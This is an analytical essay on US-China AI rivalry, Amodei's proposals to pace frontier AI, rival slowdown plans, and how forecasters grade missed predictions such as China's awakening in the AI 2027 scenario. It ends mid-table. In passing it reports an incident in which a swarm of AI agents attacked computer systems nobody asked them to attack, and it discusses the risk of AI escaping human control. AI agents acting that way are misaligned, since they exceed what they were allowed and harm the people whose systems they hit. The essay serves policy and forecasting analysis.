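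The other main danger would be concentrated power. If a six-month lead could leave a foreign opponent defenceless, as American officials fear, a company six months ahead of everyone else might have a similar advantage over its own government. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off after employees protest. Without a Chinese project, no foreign AI would be strong enough to resist whoever controlled OpenBrain's.

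On the other hand, the rivalry is Washington's reason for concentrating power. Because of it, Washington plans in August 2027 to take other companies' datacentres and, in the slowdown ending, merges the leading projects. Without a Chinese rival, those companies would be more likely to stay independent. In July 2027 they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but fail because the President supports OpenBrain. They might do better if OpenBrain could not claim that such rules would help China.

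American companies could check one another more effectively if the gap between them were small. If the second company is a month behind OpenBrain, it can offer the government an alternative and may be able to detect what OpenBrain's AI is doing. If it is nine months behind during a fast takeoff, it probably can do neither.

### When takeoff causes the awakening

In the cases so far, China's awakening may or may not happen before a takeoff. A takeoff could also cause the awakening. An American company might speed up its research for its own reasons, and Beijing might react only when the results became impossible to ignore.

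The scenarios already present some of China's actions as responses to American progress. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary acts because China is falling behind, and he orders the theft after learning what Agent-2 can do. In AI Futures Project's variant, spies at each of the leading American companies also report on Agent-2 before Beijing orders the theft. In Dean's story, American companies' success triggers the chip subsidies.

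Hacking may well be what makes a government take AI seriously. Alexander predicts in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI's hacking will scare people before its ability to help terrorists make biological weapons does. A government can see that a successful cyberattack matters without having an opinion on superintelligence. A JPMorganChase report warns that the time between a technical milestone and a geopolitical turning point is shrinking faster than governments or companies are prepared for.

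China would have fewer options if its leaders first took AGI seriously in the middle of a takeoff. Suppose they do so in July 2027, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI. Superintelligence is then five months away, which is too little time to merge China's AI companies or build a large datacentre. Beijing could still try to steal a model, sabotage American datacentres, threaten Taiwan or negotiate. Most of these options are more dangerous than pooling compute, even though China would have done nothing to start the takeoff.

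Negotiation might also become more attractive to China. In *AI 2027*, China offers its largest concessions in November, when it is three months behind and afraid. Without a national project, China would have even more reason to want a pause but less to offer in return, because it would have no comparable project to stop.

If OpenBrain hid its progress well, Beijing would react later and have less time to help its own companies catch up. Beijing would then discover all at once that it was far behind, with only the quick and dangerous options left. Earlier disclosure would give China more time to compete and both governments more time to talk.

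If China's awakening did come after the acceleration, people could easily confuse cause and effect. A Chinese national project and a rapid American takeoff might both appear in 2027, and people might conclude that the race had caused the takeoff to be rapid. The dates would help to settle this, because a Chinese project that started in 2027 could not explain the earlier acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, though it could still affect what happened next.

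## Whether the leading country would slow down without a close rival

In *AI 2027*, the committee overseeing OpenBrain hears that slowing down is too risky because China is two months behind. A slowdown might be just as unlikely without China if American companies have enough other reasons to keep going. The question became less hypothetical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and explained how far competition with China should limit the slowdown.

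### What Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

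He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He proposed that companies give these evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluator proposal without waiting for anyone else.

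Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's condition that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slowed down by more than that, Amodei argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and might then lose control of their AI or, if they kept control, use it to dominate democracies militarily.

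*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible American law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. One limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve its alignment work.

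Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A week later, Amodei sounded more open to a joint pause. On 6 December he wrote that the United States should not pause alone, and he called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries took part, but doubted it would last (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

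### How much of his argument depends on China

Only one of Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a pause involves China. The other two are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He could still cite both if China dropped out of the competition, so his proposal would not become a pause.

The lack of a close rival could make the slowdown much longer. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. The gap between the best public American and Chinese models was about three months in early December, which is between an eighth and a quarter of the time he wants. By his reasoning, then, China prevents most of the slowdown he thinks would be useful.

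He would deal with this partly by lengthening the lead. According to Shultz, he wants to end sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on unauthorised distillation and improve security at AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

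The lead may also shrink more slowly than Amodei's condition implies. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, raises the possibility that Chinese companies depend so heavily on the public abilities of American models that a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. If this dependence accounted for half of their progress, a four-month delay by American companies would set Chinese companies back two months, and the lead would shrink by two months instead of four.

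Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The essay also suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would protect the lead but do little about Amodei's first concern, which is AI speeding up research inside the companies.

### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project replied the day after the second essay appeared. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed many of Amodei's measures but disagreed about how much time safety requires. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland took this to imply that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, although Amodei had not said so explicitly.

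The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Its staff do not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead is far shorter than the slowdown they think is needed, so they think an agreement with China is probably necessary.

Part of this disagreement is about how much safety is enough. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei expects, and still leave more risk than the AI Futures Project would accept. Cutting the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%, for example, would be a large reduction, but few people would call 10% very small. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make AI safe enough.

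Lifland also used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time the waiting periods would gain. The figures are medians from very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

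Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A delay of a few months is far shorter than the many years the AI Futures Project wants. But by these estimates, it could still use up the whole American lead if China did not slow down as well, so even Amodei's fairly short waiting period might exceed the limit he set in September.

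The two sides also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute companies use for AI research. Officials applying Amodei's rule would have to judge whether a model was safe enough, and Lifland thinks such judgements will inevitably be contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap on compute would probably be easier to include in a treaty, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can assess alignment.

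The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Under this fallback, which the project calls Plan B, the United States would still go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down.

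Plan B is close to Amodei's starting position, since both would let the American lead determine how slowly companies can go. The AI Futures Project mainly differs in that it would first find out whether China would agree to something better.

An early pause is a risky way to test China's intentions, because three months of talks could use up the US lead in public models if China kept going at its present speed. China might also refuse a deal without being determined to race, which plausibly describes its current position. In that case, the AI Futures Project's condition, taken literally, would keep the United States paused while Chinese companies overtook it for ordinary commercial reasons.

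### Plan A: a rival that cooperates

*AI 2040* describes what the AI Futures Project's staff hope such talks could achieve. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. The agreement, which the authors call Plan A, delays superintelligence by ten years.

Under Plan A, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The United States gives up most of its lead rather than using it to make time for safety work, and safety comes from everyone moving slowly together. Sharing the technology also addresses the AI Futures Project's other great fear, that a handful of people could control the world's only superintelligences for several months.

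Public research also helps each government check what the other is doing, because a company would have to explain any sudden improvement. The countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The name suggests that each could destroy the other's datacentres if the agreement collapsed, much as nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation.

A secret project would still be a serious problem over such a long period, because a level of cheating that would be tolerable during a one-year pause might ruin a ten-year slowdown. *AI 2027* considers it tolerable for a while if a hidden datacentre keeps 5% of a country's former compute. Over ten years, that would add up to about six months of research at full speed. With 10%, it would add up to a year, which could be enough for an entire takeoff. The secret project could also use everything that other researchers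 had published.

*AI 2040* recommends that Beijing and Washington sign an agreement, so it is not evidence that they would. But the AI Futures Project intends its account of what would happen after they signed as a prediction, so readers can use it to judge whether an agreement would work.

China might find these terms easier to accept than the United States would. Because it is behind, China would gain access to American research and time to catch up, while the United States would give up its main advantage. In *AI 2027*, too, Washington turns down China's offers.

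A bigger problem may be that an agreement in 2029 would come too late to prevent the fastest part of takeoff if AI research is fully automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now forecasts. This helps explain why the project's staff want a pause now, before any deal.

### Doubts about a deal

China's foreign ministry first responded to Amodei's proposal by dismissing calls for pacing as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks this partly reflected opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. Chinese leaders' warnings later that autumn fit this prediction, although neither government agreed to limit AI.

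The United States is also reluctant to cooperate. Leicht notes that Trump showed no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Others oppose the idea itself. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Leavy (2026) makes a similar objection in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

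It is still worth asking China whether it would slow down. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September talks that the two countries should discuss the risk of losing control of AI and start considering how to moderate the speed of its development. The think tank did not expect a treaty, but thought that failing to test China's willingness would be more foolish than trying. Talks also require much less sacrifice than a pause, because American companies can keep working while diplomats find out what China would accept.

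### What a lead is for

Amodei wants the United States to lead partly because he thinks that if it were neck and neck with China, almost nothing would stop either country from pushing ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that both would see enormous economic and military value in AI, and that only very strong evidence of danger might restrain them.

This agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead allows more safety and reducing hostility helps just as much. Policies that lengthen the lead by cutting off a rival's chip supply may increase hostility, which would cancel out some of the benefit.

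Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it needs to lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories. An advantage becomes dangerous when it lets one side do something to the other that it could not do before, such as launch cyberattacks that the victim cannot detect or recover from. A small lead on a general test may not provide any such ability, so Washington could allow a longer slowdown than if it treated every Chinese advance as a military threat.

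Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI could escape human control while assuming that the same AI would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and discusses military domination as what could happen if they kept control. But if they are more likely to lose control, reaching superintelligence first would give China much less of an advantage, and Americans would have a weaker reason to hurry.

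China may also see a growing American lead as a threat. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought the United States was close to AGI. In that case, a lead long enough to give American companies time for safety work would also give China a reason to attack before they finished.

Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. The party journal's warning about human extinction makes that assumption harder to defend, but it does not show that Chinese companies would be more careful than American ones.

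### Obstacles at home

Even if China signed an agreement or stopped trying to catch up, American companies would still have to decide what counts as slow enough. Leicht asks whether a standard should limit models' capabilities, the compute used for research or the way companies divide their resources. The companies would then need a way to check one another, and if even one major developer refused to join, nearly all the risk would remain. Some people argue that the president could use antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to stop the companies from coordinating.

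American AI companies would also still have financial reasons not to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the present danger on a few companies racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic is winning. Amodei described a similar pressure, without mentioning China, when he explained how Anthropic's pretraining delay set the company back. According to Lotz, he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

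The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger and continue because each thinks it would be worse for someone else to win, whether Xi Jinping or the head of another American company. Without a close Chinese rival, they could still use the same reasoning about one another. The AI Futures Project also does not expect the winner of the race to slow down unilaterally, partly because it doubts that the winner will have much of a lead.

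The American government could solve many of these domestic problems by letting companies coordinate, setting a common limit and punishing anyone who broke it. China still matters because officials have a reason not to do this as long as they think China getting ahead is the biggest risk. If China were not a close rival, they would lose that reason, but they would still have to want a slowdown, and companies could still lobby against one.

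Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down a little even with close competitors. But Lifland estimates that the delay gained only a few days, which shows how little voluntary restraint achieves at present.

### When Germany dropped out

In one well-known case, a leading country learned that its main rival had fallen far behind. The United States began the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how close Germany was.

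In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Some American officials wanted more proof, and the mission kept searching until the following spring but found nothing that changed his conclusion.

The Manhattan Project continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

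Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb program. According to most accounts, he was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few worried about their careers, but most were content to let other people decide how to use it. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was writing four decades later, so he may not have remembered the exact words.

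The project continued after its original reason was gone because it had a new target, a possible future rival, and thousands of people who wanted to finish what they had started. Similarly, a company that began automating AI research to beat China might continue because customers were paying for the results, or because its researchers wanted to know whether the next model would work.

The case is much weaker evidence about a leader with no enemies, because the United States was still at war with Japan. American planners had considered Japanese targets as early as 1943. In September 1944, two months before Goudsmit read the papers in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Japan was not close to building its own bomb, so the race was effectively over, but the United States still had a use for the weapon. The case therefore doesn't show what it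 would have done in peacetime.

The German threat may also have mattered more to the others than Rotblat's lone departure suggests. The findings about Germany were secret, and many people on the project did not know about them in 1944. By July 1945 everyone knew that Germany had lost, and about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition in which the physicist Leo Szilard noted that the danger of a German bomb had passed. Even they asked the President only to restrict the bomb's use, not to end the project.

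AI researchers have been more outspoken. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools to pace automated AI development, according to Singer. They also have a reason for caution that the bomb's builders mostly lacked, because a misaligned AI would endanger the country that built it as well as its enemies. A leader with no close rival would therefore have more to gain from slowing down than the United States did in 1944. But Roosevelt could have stopped the Manhattan Project with an order, whereas a president would probably need Congress to pass a law to stop several private AI companies.

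## How forecasters have handled predicted events that missed their date

*AI 2027* dated the start of China's national AI project to mid-2026, but that date passed with no public sign of one. Supporters of the scenario can argue that the project is merely late or never mattered much to the forecast, while critics can argue that nobody should trust the rest of the scenario. How forecasters graded similar misses in the past helps to show how much weight each argument deserves.

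### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. In their method, a forecaster writes down a detailed path, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it or veering off. If events are following it, the forecaster speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match the pace of events.

For the check, they calculated a pace for each measurable prediction. If the scenario has some quantity doubling in six months and it really takes a year, the pace is 50%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities, so they averaged within categories before combining them. This gave about 65%, lower than the 75% that a plain average of all 15 would have given. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% because new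 data had come in.

The results behind the single figure vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The worst result was for how much AI was speeding up AI research, which had a pace of 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that this trend had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point, because he and Lifland had since decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario.

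The grading covers almost nothing about geopolitics. Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the text for 2025 almost sentence by sentence, including the passage about OpenBrain's two arms races. They commented on how much AI was helping with coding, but not on whether anyone was in an arms race. China's awakening was not due for another few months, so they had no reason to grade it. They did find one miss that bears on rivalry. The leading American companies were only zero to two months apart, while the scenario had them three to nine months apart.

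The method also suits politics badly. It can measure revenue growth as a percentage of the predicted rate, but a government either starts a national project or doesn't, so the method can only move the date of that decision. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at a pace of 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic moves an awakening in July 2026, 15 months after publication, to March 2027, or to December 2026 at a pace of 75%.

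On that schedule, China's awakening is hardly late. But METR's later estimate of research speed at Anthropic matched a point in the scenario around April 2027. If AI's contribution to research alarms governments, the awakening is about nine months overdue. The General Secretary in the story reacts to falling behind, and he might notice revenue and public models sooner than a speed-up inside one company. A forecaster could therefore defend either measure, but it would be unfair to use the slow one for the politics and the fast one for the technology.

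### FutureSearch and the missing rival

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own, more cautious forecast to the research behind *AI 2027*. It expected the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, in 2032. A year later, in April 2026, its *AI 2027 Update* moved that date to 2031, partly because so much of the scenario seemed to be coming true. China's predicted role was the exception. The update called China's absence over the year noticeable and treated it as evidence against China having a major role, though it allowed that China's activities might not be known.

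That conclusion may be right, but it was early. *AI 2027* also predicts a roughly quiet year up to April 2026, since China's awakening comes only in mid-2026, so the quiet doesn't favour either side. The same quiet in December would count for more, because by then the scenario has Chinese companies sharing model weights and dividing up their work.

FutureSearch also judged matches more generously than misses. It compared OpenBrain's removal of employees sympathetic to AI safety with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The political logic is similar, but one is a company removing staff and the other is a government punishing a company. By that standard, the state's reported stake in DeepSeek could count as the nationalisation of Chinese AI research. The reviewer admitted having no way to measure how many details of a story were right or how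 close they came.

FutureSearch used the same review to move its forecast date earlier and downgrade China's importance. It evidently did not think the technical forecast depended on the political one.

### Three scorecards of *Situational Awareness*

Reviewers have graded the political predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay more than those in *AI 2027*, because the essay's central claim is that a contest with China will bring the US government into AI development. Three scorecards from 2026 differ noticeably in their verdicts, though they draw on largely the same evidence.

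In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to check the essay's main claims against the evidence up to March. In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, Edison (2026) graded eight predictions in June, also with Claude's help. Dubach reviewed the evidence up to 21 May.

| Scorecard | Verdict on China | Verdict on a government AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | Competition intensified as predicted, and the Communist Party woke up. The essay missed China's own innovation and the success of open models | Behind the prediction, but the deadline has not passed |
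| Edison | No grade for an awakening. The prediction that open-source AI would fade is "Wrong" | "Open" |
| Dubach | China caught up through published research and reverse engineering, not by stealing weights | Not fulfilled so far, with a provisional verdict |

Harris's verdict that the party woke up rests on a looser definition of waking up, which is why it seems to contradict the record. When a reader objected that there was no arms race, Harris posted a reply from Claude, which cited both governments' talk of a strategic contest, a conviction for stealing Google's chip secrets and $2.5 billion of chip smuggling. These examples show competition, but not that Beijing was concentrating its resources on AGI. Another reader pointed out that Beijing had been discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200, which would be odd if it were racing to AGI. After the first complaint, Harris added a section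 on China, which the original version had said little about.

Edison's rules are the clearest of the three. Edison marks a prediction "On track" if the evidence fits its path, "Wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, "Open" if the deadline has not arrived and the evidence is mixed, and "Pending" if it is too early for any evidence to matter. Where Aschenbrenner was ambiguous, Edison graded what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, rather than the version easiest to defend afterwards.

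The verdict on open-source AI depends on that rule. Aschenbrenner expected open-source AI to fade while American companies' secret methods gave the United States a durable advantage. Edison estimated that by June the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the leaders. The very best models are still secret, which a defender could point out, but Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the companies requires the stronger claim that secrecy gives a durable advantage. Edison infers that the case for a government project is weaker too, because hoarding compute brings less power if capable AI spreads cheaply. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the open models are still too far behind to make a race less urgent.

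Edison also stated in advance what would change several verdicts. The open-source grade would go back to "Open" if the gap widened beyond about 18 months for two model generations in a row. Edison gave no such condition for the government project, though it matters more to Aschenbrenner's argument than most of the other predictions. Edison acknowledged that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will be weighted towards numbers rather than strategy.

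Dubach suggests that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about compute, electricity and investment did well because those things follow fairly steady trends, while his political forecasts did badly because they depend on elections, officials and alliances. In some cases events went the opposite way, as when Washington loosened its export controls. *AI 2027* shows a similar split. Most of the quantities it predicted have moved in the expected direction, and its clearest miss so far concerns a government decision. The sample is small, though, and several of Aschenbrenner's political deadlines are still a year or more away.

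The scorecards are also less independent than they look. Two of them relied on the same AI model for research, and Edison took some figures from Harris.

### A forecast that was too late

Political events can also happen earlier than forecast. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story built the same way as *AI 2027*. It predicted chatbots, models that reason at length before answering, and a fight over American chip exports to China. Kokotajlo put the chip controls in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten, but the United States imposed them in October 2022.

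Whether Kokotajlo's prediction of chip controls counts as a miss depends on the grading rule. It was correct if the test is whether the controls happened by mid-2024, but off by about 20 months if the test is when they happened. The first test favors forecasters who expect events too late over those who expect them too soon, so Kokotajlo would pass on chip controls but fail on an awakening that came 20 months late.

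An error of 20 months is a good result when forecasting a political event three years ahead, but in *AI 2027* it would be longer than the whole takeoff. If China's awakening came 20 months after July 2026, it would fall in March 2028, three months after the scenario's superintelligence. Even a forecaster who understands the politics well may not be able to date events precisely enough for a scenario in which a few months decide the outcome.

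Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, discussed the other misses with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He had also expected AI to master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, as a step towards useful agents. An AI played it well in 2022, and agents developed by another route.

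Kokotajlo's biggest miss was predicting a flood of AI propaganda that would split Americans into groups using separate technology, with liberals on one set of systems and conservatives on another. He thinks he extrapolated from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be openly on the left and were moderating debate accordingly. The trend then reversed, and some of the companies' leaders ended up supporting Trump.

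He was unsure how to grade this prediction. At one point he suggested that the effect might be as large as he had predicted but unnoticed, because people who run propaganda campaigns do not publish their results. In the end he agreed that he was probably just wrong. A secret Chinese project raises the same difficulty. It is possible, but a forecaster who assumes that every missing event happened in secret can never be shown to be wrong.

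### When one link in the chain fails

Kokotajlo accepted in the interview with Collier that a long, detailed story is certain to get many things wrong. A more serious objection is that one missed event can undermine the predictions that depend on it. Dubach compares Aschenbrenner's argument to a series circuit, in which one broken component stops the current. If there is no AGI by 2028, there is no imminent military advantage, and so no reason for a crash government project.

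The objection is sound when each event causes the next. Aschenbrenner's argument has this form, since he gives the expected arrival of AGI as the reason for the project. But many events in a scenario, such as the choice of Tianwan for China's largest datacentre, are details included to help readers picture what happens. If they turn out wrong, the exact story is false, but its ending is not much less likely.

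China's awakening matters little to a forecast of how fast AI will improve, because OpenBrain's research hardly depends on it, but a forecast of whether Americans will slow down does depend on it.

China's role in the scenario may also shape its effect on policy. Vice President JD Vance indicated in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A reader who takes that lesson from the scenario is relying on its account of China, whether or not its authors consider that account essential.

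A forecaster can use the scenery defence after any miss, so it deserves much more trust if the forecaster said beforehand which events mattered. Lifland later listed government involvement among the points the team had tried hardest to get right, which makes it difficult to dismiss a Chinese awakening as scenery.

The same reasoning limits how much credit a forecaster should get for correct predictions. A commenter on Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one in which life goes on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first story right is weak evidence for the second unless the same causes drive both. Revenue above the forecast is therefore weak evidence for the prediction about China, and China's inaction is weak evidence against the prediction about revenue.

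### How much a missed date should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can quantify this. Here, the scenario's "political model" means the idea that Chinese leaders will respond to rapid AI progress with a national AGI project. The numbers are invented to show the method.

Suppose someone initially gives the political model a 0.5 probability of being right. The chance of an awakening by the predicted date is 0.6 if the model is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, since China might still start such a project for some other reason. The date then passes without an awakening.

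- If the model is right, the chance of seeing no awakening was 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Multiplied by the starting probability, this gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- If the model is wrong, the chance of seeing no awakening was 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- The new probability that the model is right is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33.

So the miss should lower this person's confidence in the political model from a half to a third. That is a substantial drop, but the model is still far from refuted, because even its supporters gave the event a 40% chance of missing its date.

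The probability that the model is right falls less if an awakening could be hidden. Suppose an awakening has a 25% chance of leaving no public trace by December. The chance of seeing nothing is then 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.25) = 0.55 if the model is right, and 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.85 if it is wrong. The new probability is 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.85), or about 0.39.

A miss is also weaker evidence if people already thought the event unlikely by that date. Around October 2025, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, put the chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research by the end of 2026 at 13%. Suppose the chance was 20% if the political model was right and 6% if it was wrong, which averages to 13% if the two cases are equally likely. A miss would then lower the model's probability only from 0.5 to about 0.46, because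 a miss was likely even if the model was right.

The more another forecast depends on the political model, the more the miss should change it. The table again uses the simple case, in which the model's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

| Forecast | Chance if the political model is right | Chance if it is wrong | Overall chance before the miss | Overall chance after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
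| Takeoff by the end of 2028, if rivalry hardly affects the pace | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| Takeoff by the end of 2028, if rivalry largely sets the pace | 60% | 25% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
| China steals an American model's weights by the end of 2028 | 50% | 20% | 35% | 30% |

Two people who both start at 42.5% for takeoff by 2028 should therefore respond differently to China's inaction. Someone who thinks automated research sets the pace should lower the estimate by less than one percentage point, while someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner about rivalry should lower it by almost six. In November 2026, after the awakening had failed to appear, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, which makes sense if its staff hold the first view.

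Neither person can keep both the rivalry explanation and an unchanged date without some other evidence that offsets the miss.

### Only wrong about the timing

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political experts' predictions and checking them. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the experts were badly overconfident. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, he said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton).

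Tetlock also went back to the experts whose predictions had failed and asked them to explain why. In the chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he studied how well their explanations protected their original beliefs. Experts commonly said that they were wrong only about the timing and that the event was still coming. Others said that it had nearly happened, or that theirs was the right mistake to make because the opposite mistake would have been worse.

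The explanations were sometimes reasonable. A country can come close to breaking up without doing so, and Kokotajlo's prediction of chip controls shows that someone can understand the causes of an event and still get its date wrong. But the experts showed bias in how they applied these defences. According to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a jasoncollins.blog review of the book, many experts excused their own near misses, but almost none asked for the same leniency towards other people's. Even after Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for some of these excuses, the experts who explained everything with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, did worse than those who drew on many.

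Suppose a critic of *AI 2027* had predicted that Washington and Beijing would sign a treaty limiting AI by mid-2026, and now explained that the treaty was just taking longer than expected. Supporters of the scenario who would dismiss that explanation should be wary of saying that China's awakening is merely late. Likewise, critics who say that one missed date discredits the scenario should ask whether they would abandon their own view of China after one surprising announcement from Beijing.

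The timing defence also becomes weaker each time someone uses it. Suppose the person whose confidence fell to 0.33 sets a new date a year later. If the political model is right, the chance of an awakening by then is 0.5, and if it is wrong, the chance is 0.1. A second miss would lower their confidence to (0.33 × 0.5) ÷ (0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.9), or about 0.21. "Not yet" is a reasonable answer if the person giving it also lowers their confidence, but Tetlock's experts mostly kept theirs and changed only the date.

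### The missile gap

American forecasts about a rival have repeatedly missed their dates before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and then launched the first satellite. For the next four years, American officials, generals and politicians warned of a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States.

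The table compares some of the forecasts with the number of ICBMs the Soviet Union had actually deployed.

| Who made the forecast | For when | Predicted Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
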